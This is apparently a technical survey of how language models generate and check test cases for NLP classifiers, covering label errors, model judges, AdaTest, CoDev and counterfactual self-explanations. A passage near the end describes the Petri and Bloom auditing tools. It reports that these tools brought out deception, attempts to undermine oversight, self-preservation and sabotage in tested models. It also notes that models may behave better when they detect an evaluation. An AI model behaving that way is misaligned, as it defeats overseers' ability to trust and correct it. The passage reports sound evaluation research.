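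The effect of wrong labels on a list of bugs is worse. If the target is right 95% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, a test of 1,000 variants reports 140 failures, of which only 45 are real. In the other 95, the target was right and the label was wrong. The share of false failures grows as the target improves. With a target that is right 99% of the time and the same 10% of wrong labels, the test reports 9 real failures and 99 false ones.

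This calculation assumes that the target is right equally often whether or not the edit changed the label. That probably overestimates the target's accuracy on the changed variants. An accidental label change is often subtle, and a target that misses it will repeat the old label, which matches the key and so counts as correct. If the target were right on only half of the changed variants, measured accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 90.5%. The drop would look smaller, but 50 mistakes in every 1,000 variants would go unrecorded.

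SNLI has three labels, so a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label. Under the same independence assumption, wrong labels on about 7% of GPT-4o's variants would explain the whole fall from 86.3% to 80.6%. For Llama 2 13B, the share would have to be between 44 and 52%. Nobody has published the true shares, but 7% is no higher than the error rates people have found when checking other generated texts.

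### What people find when they check

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, checked tests from older word-replacement tools, including BAE and CheckList. The tests were 8,000 variants of texts for sentiment analysis, natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, and all were supposed to keep the original labels. The BERT-based models under test failed 3,262 of them.

Huang and colleagues then sampled 500 of the failures and showed each to three workers, who labelled the text and rated on a five-point scale how well it kept the original's meaning and how naturally it read. The workers found 71% of the variants inconsistent in meaning and 57% unnatural, while 15% had neither fault. In 44% of cases, the workers' label differed from the assumed one, so the reported failure was a false alarm.

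The 44% applies to reported failures, where wrong labels collect, and not to all 8,000 tests. Scaled up, it gives about 1,435 false alarms and 1,827 real failures. (The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real ones.)

A variant can differ in meaning from the original and still have the right label, depending on the task. Changing "I enjoyed watching the film at home" to "I enjoyed watching the film at the cinema" does not affect the sentiment. But in an inference task where the second sentence is "I went out to see the film", the same edit to the first sentence changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

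AEON filters such tests. Its designers noticed that ordinary similarity scores barely change when one word in a long sentence is replaced, even if that word is crucial to the meaning. BERT also gives opposites such as "reject" and "accept" a high similarity, 0.846. AEON therefore also compares the few words around each edit and gives extra weight to the worst match. Changing "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" gave a score of 0.58, well below the cutoff of 0.87 for sentiment. To score naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and measures how likely it is in that position according to BERT.

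Of the reported failures that AEON let through, 26.2% were false alarms. This is an improvement on 44%, but a developer would still waste time on about one report in four.

Language models have largely fixed unnatural text in generated tests, but wrong labels remain a problem. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open language model, using rules such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". Simple programs made the mechanical edits, and Hermes 2 wrote the more complex ones.

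On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. The researchers read 967 of these and judged 62% to be real failures. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. Hermes 2, for example, was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" and turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers, which could count two replies as different when both meant "unknown". *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70% depending on the edit and the task.

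Developers who rerun failed tests to weed out false alarms can't assume that a failure is real because it always recurs, since a question broken by a faulty edit is broken on every run. When Cho and colleagues ran each test ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real failures.

### Can another model check the labels?

Replacing the human readers with a judge, a model that labels the edited texts, would be much cheaper. *Truth or Twist?* tested how well this works for edits meant to change the label. Wang and colleagues had their five generators, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, write edits with FIZLE's guided prompts and with FLARE. They then gave the edits to 15 judge models and compared the judges' labels with those of their 90 human readers. The readers covered 45 texts per dataset, and at least two of them labeled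 each edit. The datasets were AG News, SNLI and SST2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews.

The study sorts the judges by their relationship to the generator:

- The judge is the generator itself.
- The judge is another model from the same family.
- The judge is a distilled model, with the same size and design as the generator but extra training on the output of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1.
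- The judge is independent, meaning that it comes from another family. Some independent judges, such as BERT and RoBERTa, had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, on the dataset in question. Others, such as Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large, had not.

Wang and colleagues counted how often judges in each group came closest to the readers' flip rate and how often they were furthest from it. Independent judges without fine-tuning did best, coming closest 2.17 times for every time they were furthest away. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned independent judges.

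The table shows one example, the 45 edits per dataset that Qwen2.5-14B wrote with FIZLE. Each figure is the percentage of these edits that a judge gave a new label.

| Judge | Relationship to the generator | AG News | SST2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | | 84 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 58 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 69 | 98 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 64 | 96 | 91 |
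| Phi4-14B | Independent, not fine-tuned | 71 | 93 | 87 |
| Mistral-Large | Independent, not fine-tuned | 62 | 93 | 82 |
| BERT | Independent, fine-tuned | 27 | 87 | 73 |
| RoBERTa | Independent, fine-tuned | 27 | 87 | 58 |

Independence doesn't guarantee agreement with the readers. Phi4-14B came closest to them on AG News, but the distilled model came closest on SNLI, and the two fine-tuned classifiers came closest on SST2.

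Being good at the task doesn't make a model a reliable judge either. BERT was far better than Phi4-14B at classifying ordinary AG News articles, with an F1 score of 95 against 80, yet it detected only 27% of the topic changes in the edited ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that training judges on the dataset biases them. BERT may also have learned patterns in the original articles that remain after an edit, such as the way a sports report opens.

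The paper describes its gaps as the judges' rates minus the readers' rates, but they must be the readers' rates minus the judges'. On SNLI, the readers' rate was 100% and all the gaps are positive, so the paper's description would put the judges' rates above 100%. The judges therefore mostly missed label changes on AG News and SNLI but reported too many on SST2, so no single correction could fix both errors.

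Even the best judges differed from the readers by an average of 22.78 points. The disagreement over individual texts could be larger, because a judge can match the readers' total while choosing different texts.

The readers' own accuracy is less certain. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their instructions also described the study as being about predicting a model's behaviour from explanations, which is not quite the same task as giving the correct label. On SST2, all seven models in the table labelled the sentiment as changed far more often than the readers did. Sentiment classification is easy for language models, so I would not assume that the readers' labels were always more accurate.

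 Some of the gap on SST2 may come from careless reading.

Some edited texts have no correct label, and a careful tester would discard them. Llama3-70B only partly turned a report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson into a business story. In the edited version, Johnson struck out 14 "deals" and his team ended a losing streak "in the stock market", but the team still beat the New York Mets. A distilled DeepSeek judge generated reasoning about both topics, then labeled the text business.

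If the readers' labels are roughly right, many edits failed to change the label as instructed. Depending on the generator and method, 62 to 87% of edits changed the label on AG News and 42 to 73% did on SST2. A tester who assumed that every edit had worked would have had the wrong label for at least a quarter of the SST2 texts. FIZLE's test variants may have the intended label more often, since keeping a label is presumably easier than changing it.

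More recent judges can also miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits ought to change the verdict, and the researchers used separate model families to write, verify and judge the texts. At comparable levels of stability, the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different verdict. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader, such as by changing "this basin" to "all basins", than when it made the claim more certain.

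This kind of error is a particular problem for variants that are supposed to keep their label, because a judge that tends to repeat its earlier verdict will approve most of them, including those whose label has changed. The exact rates may not apply to film reviews, where a change of sentiment is usually easier to see than an overconfident claim.

Choosing a judge by its published agreement with human labels does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program could reproduce 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets from surface features of the text alone. A judge can therefore match some of the human labels without understanding what it is judging.

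### Checks in current use

One common safeguard is to have outside models answer the edited text without seeing the expected label. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of written text. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered the edited task, and a failure counted only if both gave the original label.

A decision model called Jev failed on at least one edited version of 69.7% of the texts it had originally answered correctly. That figure fell to 36.6% when only edits whose labels outside models had confirmed were counted. For another model, AutoTrust, it fell from 48.8% to 12.5%. About half of Jev's apparent failures and three quarters of AutoTrust's had therefore depended on edits with unconfirmed labels.

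Some of those edits may have been valid. On the task of predicting whether a market price would rise or fall, the check cut Jev's failure rate from 85.9% to 19.7%. An outside model can easily get such a forecast wrong even if the edit did no damage, and the check then discards a valid test. The check can also let a bad test through when both outside models miss the same change. Lan and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the meaning of the original and edited texts, and people made the final decision on the text edits for the published benchmark.

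Other researchers check a sample by hand. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 SNLI variants intended to change the label. The researchers reviewed 10% of them, were satisfied with the labels, and decided that an automated check was unnecessary. If those 300 variants contained no errors, the error rate in the full set would probably be below 1%. But reviewers who know which label an edit was meant to produce may be inclined to agree with it.

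*EST-PRM* (2026) reports a stricter audit of tests for models that grade the steps in mathematical reasoning. Three experts examined 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of alteration or the tested model's score. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the alteration added unnecessary steps, the final answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning remained valid in 96.4%. Removing invalid items left 4,687 of the 5,000 altered solutions. Rewritten reviews would probably not do as well in such an audit, because these alterations followed fixed rules and the problems had definite answers.

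A hand-checked sample can also be used to correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity, *q₁*, is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct, and its specificity, *q₀*, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks as incorrect. If *θ* is the target's true accuracy and *p* the share of answers that the judge marks as correct, then

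*p* = *q₁θ* + (1 − *q₀*)(1 − *θ*)

and therefore

*θ* = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)

In the earlier example, an answer key with 10% wrong labels can be treated as a judge with *q₀* = *q₁* = 0.9. Correcting the measured 86% gives (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, which is the true 95%.

The correction depends on how precisely the checked sample estimates the label error rate. Suppose a tester checks 100 variants and finds ten wrong labels. The true error rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18%. The target's corrected accuracy is 90% if the error rate is 5%, and reaches 100% if it is 14%, so the tester could not tell whether the variants had exposed a weakness.

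*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates may differ between the models it evaluates, so researchers should not apply the same correction to several models without justifying it. When two models score nearly the same, even a small error left after correction can reverse their ranking.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using generated variants to find the broad areas where a target model fails, then having people write or check examples in those areas. People would then focus on the reported failures, where wrong labels are most concentrated. This approach would miss mistakes that a wrong label had marked as correct, so people would also need to check some of the variants that the model passed.

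## How can a language model find failures that no one thought to test for?

FIZLE and the other editing methods start from existing texts, so they test the target only on similar texts. If no review in a collection mentions that its writer is an immigrant, small edits are unlikely to produce one that does. A generator can write new sentences on any subject, but a good target will label most of them correctly. The difficulty is steering the generator towards mistakes that nobody has described yet.

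### A search that follows the target's answers

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, use the target's own answers to steer. Their tool, AdaTest, keeps tests in folders called topics. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, which can be as loose as "the label should not be negative". A round of testing has four steps:

1. The program lists seven tests from a topic in a prompt, and the generator, OpenAI's GPT-3, adds another item to the list. The program typically collects 25 to 150 such additions.
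2. The target labels every new sentence. The program then sorts the sentences by how close the target comes to failing, for example by the probability it gives to "negative".
3. The user reads the top few, throws out those with a wrong expectation and saves the rest, opening a subtopic if a theme emerges.
4. The program builds the next prompt from the saved tests, favouring those that the target failed or nearly failed.

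If the program always chose the highest-scoring tests for the prompt, GPT-3 would soon produce only variations of one sentence. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to the scores, skips a test a quarter of the time, and lowers the scores of tests that resemble those already in the prompt.

In the paper's main example, a user tests whether Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier labels statements about identity as negative when it should not. The starting tests, such as "I am an Asian man", came from CheckList and had exposed no failures of this kind. In the first round, GPT-3 suggested "I am a racial minority", which the classifier labelled negative. It also suggested "I am tired of being silenced", which the user ignored because the sentence is negative. The user then made subtopics for race and immigration and opened the one on immigration, where the classifier had only come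 close to failing. The next suggestions produced stronger failures, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". Further rounds led to subjects that were not in the starting tests, including "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing".

In one user's tests on negation, the target gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. The user then saved sentences with increasingly high probabilities: "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28), a similar sentence about Thai escargot (0.6), and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94). The user could start without any failures because a sentence that made the target slightly less sure was enough to guide the search. This is harder when the target returns only labels, because a test it barely passes looks the same as one it passes easily.

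### What the five- and tenfold gains measure

Ribeiro and Lundberg report that experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with a comparison tool. They also report that non-experts found about ten times as many with AdaTest in a separate study that used a different comparison tool.

The ten experts had backgrounds in machine learning and NLP. They tested the Microsoft classifier and GPT-2's sentence completions. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList, and the order of the tools was random. Every task began with a topic and four tests that the target passed. CheckList had a matching web interface that showed the target's answers immediately, so the gain did not come from a better interface. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest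 in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

The other study had 24 participants in the United States with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They tested the Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is, by looking for political opinions that they would feel comfortable posting but that the API rated as toxic. On each of two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, they spent five minutes writing comments in an interface that updated the score at every keystroke, then ten minutes using AdaTest.

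AdaTest always came second, so people had already practised on the target when they started using it. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated loosely that practice improved results by a factor of 2.5 at most, based on how much people improved with the simpler interface between their first topic and their second. Even at that limit, AdaTest would still give a fourfold gain. In a separate check, six more people judged whether they might post comments written for their own political side, and approved them only half as often when the writer came from the other side. So some of the failures were sentences that the group they were written for would not have written.

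Both studies measured how fast people find failing sentences within a topic that someone else has chosen. They don't show that AdaTest uncovers five or ten times as many kinds of failure, because many failing sentences can have the same cause.

A case study provides more direct evidence of unexpected failures. A team at a large software company was building a model to pick out tasks in emails and meeting notes. It had already tested the model with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training data. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found failures on patterns they had never considered, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found errors they thought they had fixed, such as the model mistaking "John will wait for the decision" for a task.

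### Pursuing a suspicion

AdaTest users steer GPT-3 mainly by saving examples, but they can't control how its next suggestions will resemble those examples. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, wanted testers to be able to follow up on a hunch. They first watched six algorithmic-harm researchers test a sentiment classifier. One noticed that it labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that a cheerful first half could hide a bad ending. The natural next step is to ask for more sentences with that structure.

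The extended tool, AdaTest++, accepts such requests in ordinary language. It also offers five fill-in prompts based on what the researchers did, one of which asks for sentences that follow a given template. A tree of topics stays visible and shows how many tests passed and failed in each topic. Users can mark a test "Not sure" when the right answer is unclear.

Six practitioners from a technology company then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each, three on a commercial sentiment classifier and three on a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. Together they found failures on 26 topics. The classifier labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" positive, but labelled the sentence negative when "poor" replaced "wealthy". When asked to prove that the Earth is round, the bot replied that there was no scientific proof. They averaged 0.83 failures per minute, which is within the range of 0.6 to 2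 that Rastogi and colleagues give for AdaTest, although these practitioners had a broader task. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the new features helped.

Letting people pursue their suspicions can skew which tests they request and save. Two testers who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for unbiased sentences about them, which would have shown whether the mention of the group caused the result. The pass and failure counts in the tree therefore partly reflect what each person hoped to find.

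### What was left after AdaTest

AdaTest users can also repair the target model by training it on the failures, if they have training access. Repairs often create new errors. After training on immigration statements that it had wrongly classified as negative, one sentiment model started classifying even "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore alternated between searching and retraining until new failures became hard to find.

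Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, tested whether it makes sense to stop searching when the suggestions run out. They used their own tool, CoDev, to search a model for detecting duplicate questions that Ribeiro and Lundberg had already debugged in this way on six topics. Although the earlier search had run out of suggestions, CoDev quickly revealed about five more kinds of failure in each topic, with many examples of each.

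CoDev searches by comparing two models. It trains a small local model on the labelled examples from one topic, on the theory that a simple model can learn a narrow topic from little data. GPT-3 writes new sentences, and the program selects them for labelling with a probability proportional to

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|

where *f* is the target and *g* the local model. When the two give different labels, at least one is wrong, so the user's label always corrects something. Both models then train on the new labels, and the process repeats until they agree.

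Khani and Ribeiro use a toy problem to explain why this works. A model multiplies each of three input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If several sets of weights fit the data, training produces the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the topic of interest, the first two numbers are always equal, and the only example so far is (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2. The local model learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The target's original training data also included (0, 1, 1) with the answer 2, so the target learns (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

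Both models get the topic's example right, but for (0, 0, 1) the local model predicts 0 and the target model predicts 2/3. This disagreement points to the effect of the third number, which no one had tested within this topic. A person then supplies the right answer.

The two models can also agree on a wrong answer, so CoDev shows the user some sentences on which they agree, though fewer as the local model becomes more reliable. In a pilot with four users, the remaining disagreements gradually shifted to sentences that the users themselves could not label, because they had not defined the topic clearly enough.

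CoDev also checks whether fixing a model on one topic makes it worse on another. For one pair of topics, Khani and Ribeiro labelled 50 sentences where adding data on the second topic had changed the model's answer. With AdaTest's data, 24 of the 50 answers had changed from right to wrong, compared with 7 with CoDev's data.

### Searching first and reading later

AdaTest and CoDev need a person in every round, but *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) leaves the human work until after a large automatic search. Llama 2 7B generates each sentence by continuing five words taken from an existing text. The researchers collected 100,000 sentences this way for each task, had both Llama 2 and the target model label them, and kept the 10,000 on which the two models' probabilities differed most.

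People then used a count of frequent phrases to help them look for patterns in this hard subset. When they suspected a cause, they wrote a template with a known label and filled it with many words to see if the failure persisted. This produced 12 templates for sentiment and 8 for toxic language. The two sentiment classifiers were a DistilBERT model and a larger RoBERTa model, which scored 91.0% and 92.4% on a standard set of film-review excerpts. The table shows their accuracy on some of the templates, with one example of each.

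| Example | Correct label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| I thought this book was awful. I was wrong. | Positive | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| I thought this book was nice. I was wrong. | Negative | 44.8% | 57.3% |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book. | Positive | 6.0% | 91.5% |
| I was blown away by this book. | Positive | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| This book is a perfect little atrocity. | Negative | 0.0% | 0.0% |

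Llama 2 was hardly more accurate than the RoBERTa classifier, scoring 93.0% on the same excerpts. That doesn't matter much, because its answers only marked sentences for people to read. The method misses any mistake that Llama 2 and the target share, as well as failures that do not fit a template. For instance, both classifiers often misread irony, but Zhao and colleagues could not reduce it to a sentence with blanks.

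Some of the labels are debatable too. One template produces "I don't think this book is awful", which has to count as positive because the task has no neutral label. DistilBERT's 46.9% on that template may partly reflect the choice to label faint praise as positive.

### Covering the data without looking for failures

A generator can also write tests that cover the range of subjects in a dataset. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this for Amazon reviews in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing Using Clustering*. Their program embedded the reviews and grouped them into five clusters, which roughly matched the product categories. It then picked ten typical but varied reviews from each cluster. Llama 2 broke each review into about four one-sentence tests. For example, a complaint about an expensive Lego set became "Tiny box for the price! Not worth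 it." One run produced about 200 tests.

A negative review may contain praise, so a test may need a different label from the review it is based on. Llama 2 therefore labelled the tests, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They found only ten mistakes, mostly in sentences with mixed sentiment, and removed the ambiguous cases.

Accuracy, in per cent, depended on the type of classifier. The tests here came from held-out reviews and combine three runs. The last column adds five paraphrases of each test.

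| Classifier | Held-out reviews | Generated tests | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.8 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| LightGBM | 91.7 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| DistilBERT | 95.2 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| BERT | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

Logistic regression and LightGBM, which here use word frequencies, did much worse on sentences that a person would find easy, while BERT did as well as before. The method does not search for BERT's weaknesses, so this result is weak evidence that BERT has none.

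### When a tool discards the tests that everyone passes

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) automates nearly the whole process, leaving people only to adjust the prompts. A language model writes templates and lists of words to fill them, and five classifiers label each resulting test. If all five give the expected label, the program discards the test as too easy. If three or four do, it keeps the test. If two or fewer do, it treats the test as faulty and has GPT-3.5 rewrite it. Other programs then vary the tests by replacing words, adding descriptions of people, introducing misspellings and applying adversarial edits. The classifiers label these variations too, and any that all five get right are removed.

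The targets failed 30.9% of the final tests for sentiment and 34.6% for judging whether two texts mean the same. Xing and colleagues compare these figures with much lower ones from ordinary datasets and from CheckList, and conclude that their tool detects errors better. But discarding the tests that five classifiers pass raises the failure rate even if the search has found nothing new. Suppose a target fails a share *r* of the tests, and the program removes a share *d*, all of which the target passes. The failure rate becomes

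*r* / (1 − *d*)

One RoBERTa target failed 4.83% of the tests from hand-written templates in their basic form, and 29.30% after AutoTestForge had processed the same templates. Removing five of every six tests, all easy ones that the model passed, would be enough to produce that rise. The model was one of the five voters, so AutoTestForge could never discard a test that the model failed. The tool's adversarial edits also contributed, since a DistilBERT target usually failed more than half of the edited tests. The paper does not separate the effect of these edits from the effect of removing easy tests.

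The vote can also hide failures. If most of the five classifiers share a weakness, sentences that expose it fail the initial vote and are rewritten as if they were faulty. AdaTest avoids this because a person decides whether the expectation is right.

Xing and colleagues also tried the tests on four larger language models and concluded that human templates were better at exposing the models' errors. That was true for sentiment, where the failure rate was 35.3% with human templates and 20.5% with fully generated ones, but the generated templates exposed more errors in comparing the meaning of texts.

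### Evaluations written from a description

More recent tools test general-purpose language models, whose failures can be behaviours instead of wrong labels. A model might flatter a user who is losing touch with reality, or deceive the person it works for. Such behaviour may appear only after several exchanges, so these tools write whole conversations.

In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), a person describes a scenario in a short text called a seed instruction, and an auditor model plays it out with the target model. The auditor can send messages, invent software tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge then scores the conversation on several scales. The process resembles AdaTest's loop, except that a model decides what to try next. In the first trial, with 14 leading models and 111 seed instructions, Petri brought out deception,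 attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds.

Petri explores. Its companion, Bloom, measures how often one particular behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages that start from a written description of the behaviour, with or without examples. A model first works out what the description means and how the behaviour might show itself. It then invents scenarios likely to provoke it. In the third stage, a model plays the user and any software tools in conversation with the target, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. Finally, a judge gives the conversation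 a score *s* from 1 to 10. The result is the elicitation rate, the percentage of the *n* conversations that score at least 7:

elicitation rate = 100 × (1/*n*) Σ 1[*sᵢ* ≥ 7]

People still choose the behaviour, read sample conversations and adjust the settings until the scenarios capture what they mean. Gupta and colleagues say this took only a few days for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. They then measured all four in 16 models.

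To check that Bloom can detect a behaviour, its developers instructed models to adopt ten different quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 conversations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. This figure may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the developers had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of that model and one other.

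The elicitation rate also depends on which model plays the user. For a quirk that made a model steadily more peppy, most user models produced a gap of about 6 points between the quirky model and the ordinary one, but GPT-5 produced a gap of 1 point. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common these behaviours are, and ask anyone who reports a rate to include the settings that produced it.

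An automated evaluation can understate a problem as well as exaggerate it, because a target model that detects the evaluation may behave better than it would in normal use. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic.

### From failures found to failures in use

Someone deciding whether to deploy a target usually wants to know how often it will fail on the texts it will really receive. Let *u*(*x*) be the share of those texts that are identical to *x*, and let *y* be the correct label of *x*. The failure rate in use is

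*R* = Σ *u*(*x*) · 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*]

A search presents the target with a different mixture of texts, *s*(*x*), and observes

*F* = Σ *s*(*x*) · 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*]

AdaTest makes *s*(*x*) large where the target is likely to fail, so it finds failures quickly, but this also makes *F* a poor estimate of *R*. A tester could in principle correct for this by weighting each result by *u*(*x*)/*s*(*x*), but nobody knows how often a particular sentence will arrive, and *s* changes every time the user saves a test. Weighting also cannot account for failures that the search never reached.

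In CheckList, Microsoft's classifier failed only 4% of a set of clearly positive sentences and none of a set of negated positive ones. Participants in the AdaTest study still found many failures on the same topics because they searched specifically for sentences the classifier got wrong. For example, it was right about "I really liked this place" but labelled "I really like this place" neutral. CheckList's low failure rates depended on which templates happened to be written.

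Comparing two models is also unfair if the tests come from a search that adapted to only one of them. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed immigration tests on Microsoft's classifier, and Google's classifier passed them all. A single round of new suggestions then turned up "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's classifier labelled negative. Amazon's classifier passed the enlarged set but failed tests from one more round. Scores on the original tests would have made Microsoft's classifier look like the only one with the problem.

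To estimate *R*, a tester needs a random sample of real inputs with correct labels. The search can show what to look for in that sample. SynthEval's RoBERTa classifier failed on about 90% of sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." If it does equally badly on real reviews of that form, they add about 0.09 percentage points to its failure rate if they make up one review in a thousand, and about 9 points if they make up one in ten.

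## Can a language model explain its own answers with counterfactuals?

Many targets are now general-purpose language models. A tester can ask such a target what change to the input would have changed its answer, without using a separate generator. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Producing and checking one takes three steps:

1. The tester gives the model an input and records its answer.
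2. The tester asks the same model to edit the input as little as possible so that its answer would be different.
3. The tester gives the model the edited input in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the first answer or the request for an edit, and records the new answer.

The fresh context matters because the request usually names the answer the edit should produce. If the model can still see the request, it may repeat that answer without working it out from the edited text.

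In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave a 70B Llama model a school maths problem. In the problem, someone adds jelly beans to a box until it weighs 2 pounds, triples the weight with brownies, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and doubles the total with gummy worms. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a fresh context, the model answered 26. Changing the first weight to 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

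### Valid edits and minimal edits

An edit is valid if the model's answer changes as intended, and minimal if no smaller edit would have the same effect. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who earns $42,000 but would approve the same application from $50,000 upwards. The possible incomes run from zero to $200,000 in steps of $1,000. The model might offer any of these edits:

| Edited income | Answer in a fresh context | Valid | Minimal |
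|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | Refuse | No | No |
| $50,000 | Approve | Yes | Yes |
| $200,000 | Approve | Yes | No |

An applicant who relied on the first edit would be turned down again even after getting the raise. The last edit is valid but reveals almost nothing about the model's threshold. It would score as high as the $50,000 edit on validity alone, while the $45,000 edit would score best on closeness to the original.

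Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measure how far a valid edit overshoots. For inputs with *p* features, they define the distance between an input *z* and its edited version *z′* as

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) Σ |*zₖ* − *zₖ′*| / (range of feature *k*)

If *z\** is the nearest input that would change the answer, the excess distance is

*ED* = *d*(*z*, *z′*) − *d*(*z*, *z\**)

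In the loan example, the nearest successful edit has a distance of 8,000/200,000, or 0.04. The $200,000 edit has a distance of 0.79, so its excess distance is 0.75.

Nobody can reliably find *z\** in ordinary text, because the possible edits are endless. Mayne and colleagues therefore used small tables of 1,600 to 1,936 rows, each containing every combination of a few features. They ran each model on every row to see whether an edit worked and which was the smallest one that would have worked.

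### How often the answer changes

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six tasks. The table gives the percentage of valid edits for three of the models, first in a fresh context and then with the earlier conversation visible.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans | 90 / 77 | 84 / 90 | 84 / 66 |
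| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 67 / 99 | 53 / 99 | 34 / 50 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88 / 71 | 82 / 100 | 77 / 96 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94 / 86 | 98 / 99 | 92 / 54 |
| School mathematics | 13 / 61 | 0 / 86 | 3 / 54 |
| Natural language inference | 87 / 69 | 84 / 98 | 72 / 95 |

On the maths problems, Mistral Small never gave the requested number in a fresh context but gave it 86% of the time when the request was visible, probably by copying it. On film reviews, keeping the conversation visible lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 92% to 54%, so checking an edit in the same conversation can produce a misleadingly high or low score.

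The low maths scores partly reflect poor arithmetic. The researchers asked for the final number without any working, so a model could write a suitable problem and then miscalculate the answer. An edit also had to produce one exact number, so the jelly bean edit counted as a failure even though it changed the answer from 16 to 26.

The high scores on film reviews are weak evidence of self-knowledge. The model was prompted to change the sentiment of the review, not its own answer, so any model that judges sentiment roughly as people do can score well by competently reversing the review's sentiment.

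The same problem affects the study by Kalyvas and colleagues. Their basic prompt refers to "the classifier" without telling the model that it is the classifier, so an outside generator could have used the same prompt. Qwen2.5-72B changed its own answer on 94% of film reviews and 94% of inference pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B on 82% and 87%. Kalyvas and colleagues call this rate faithfulness, a word that usually means the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drives a model's output. But a changed answer does not by itself show why the model gave the original one.

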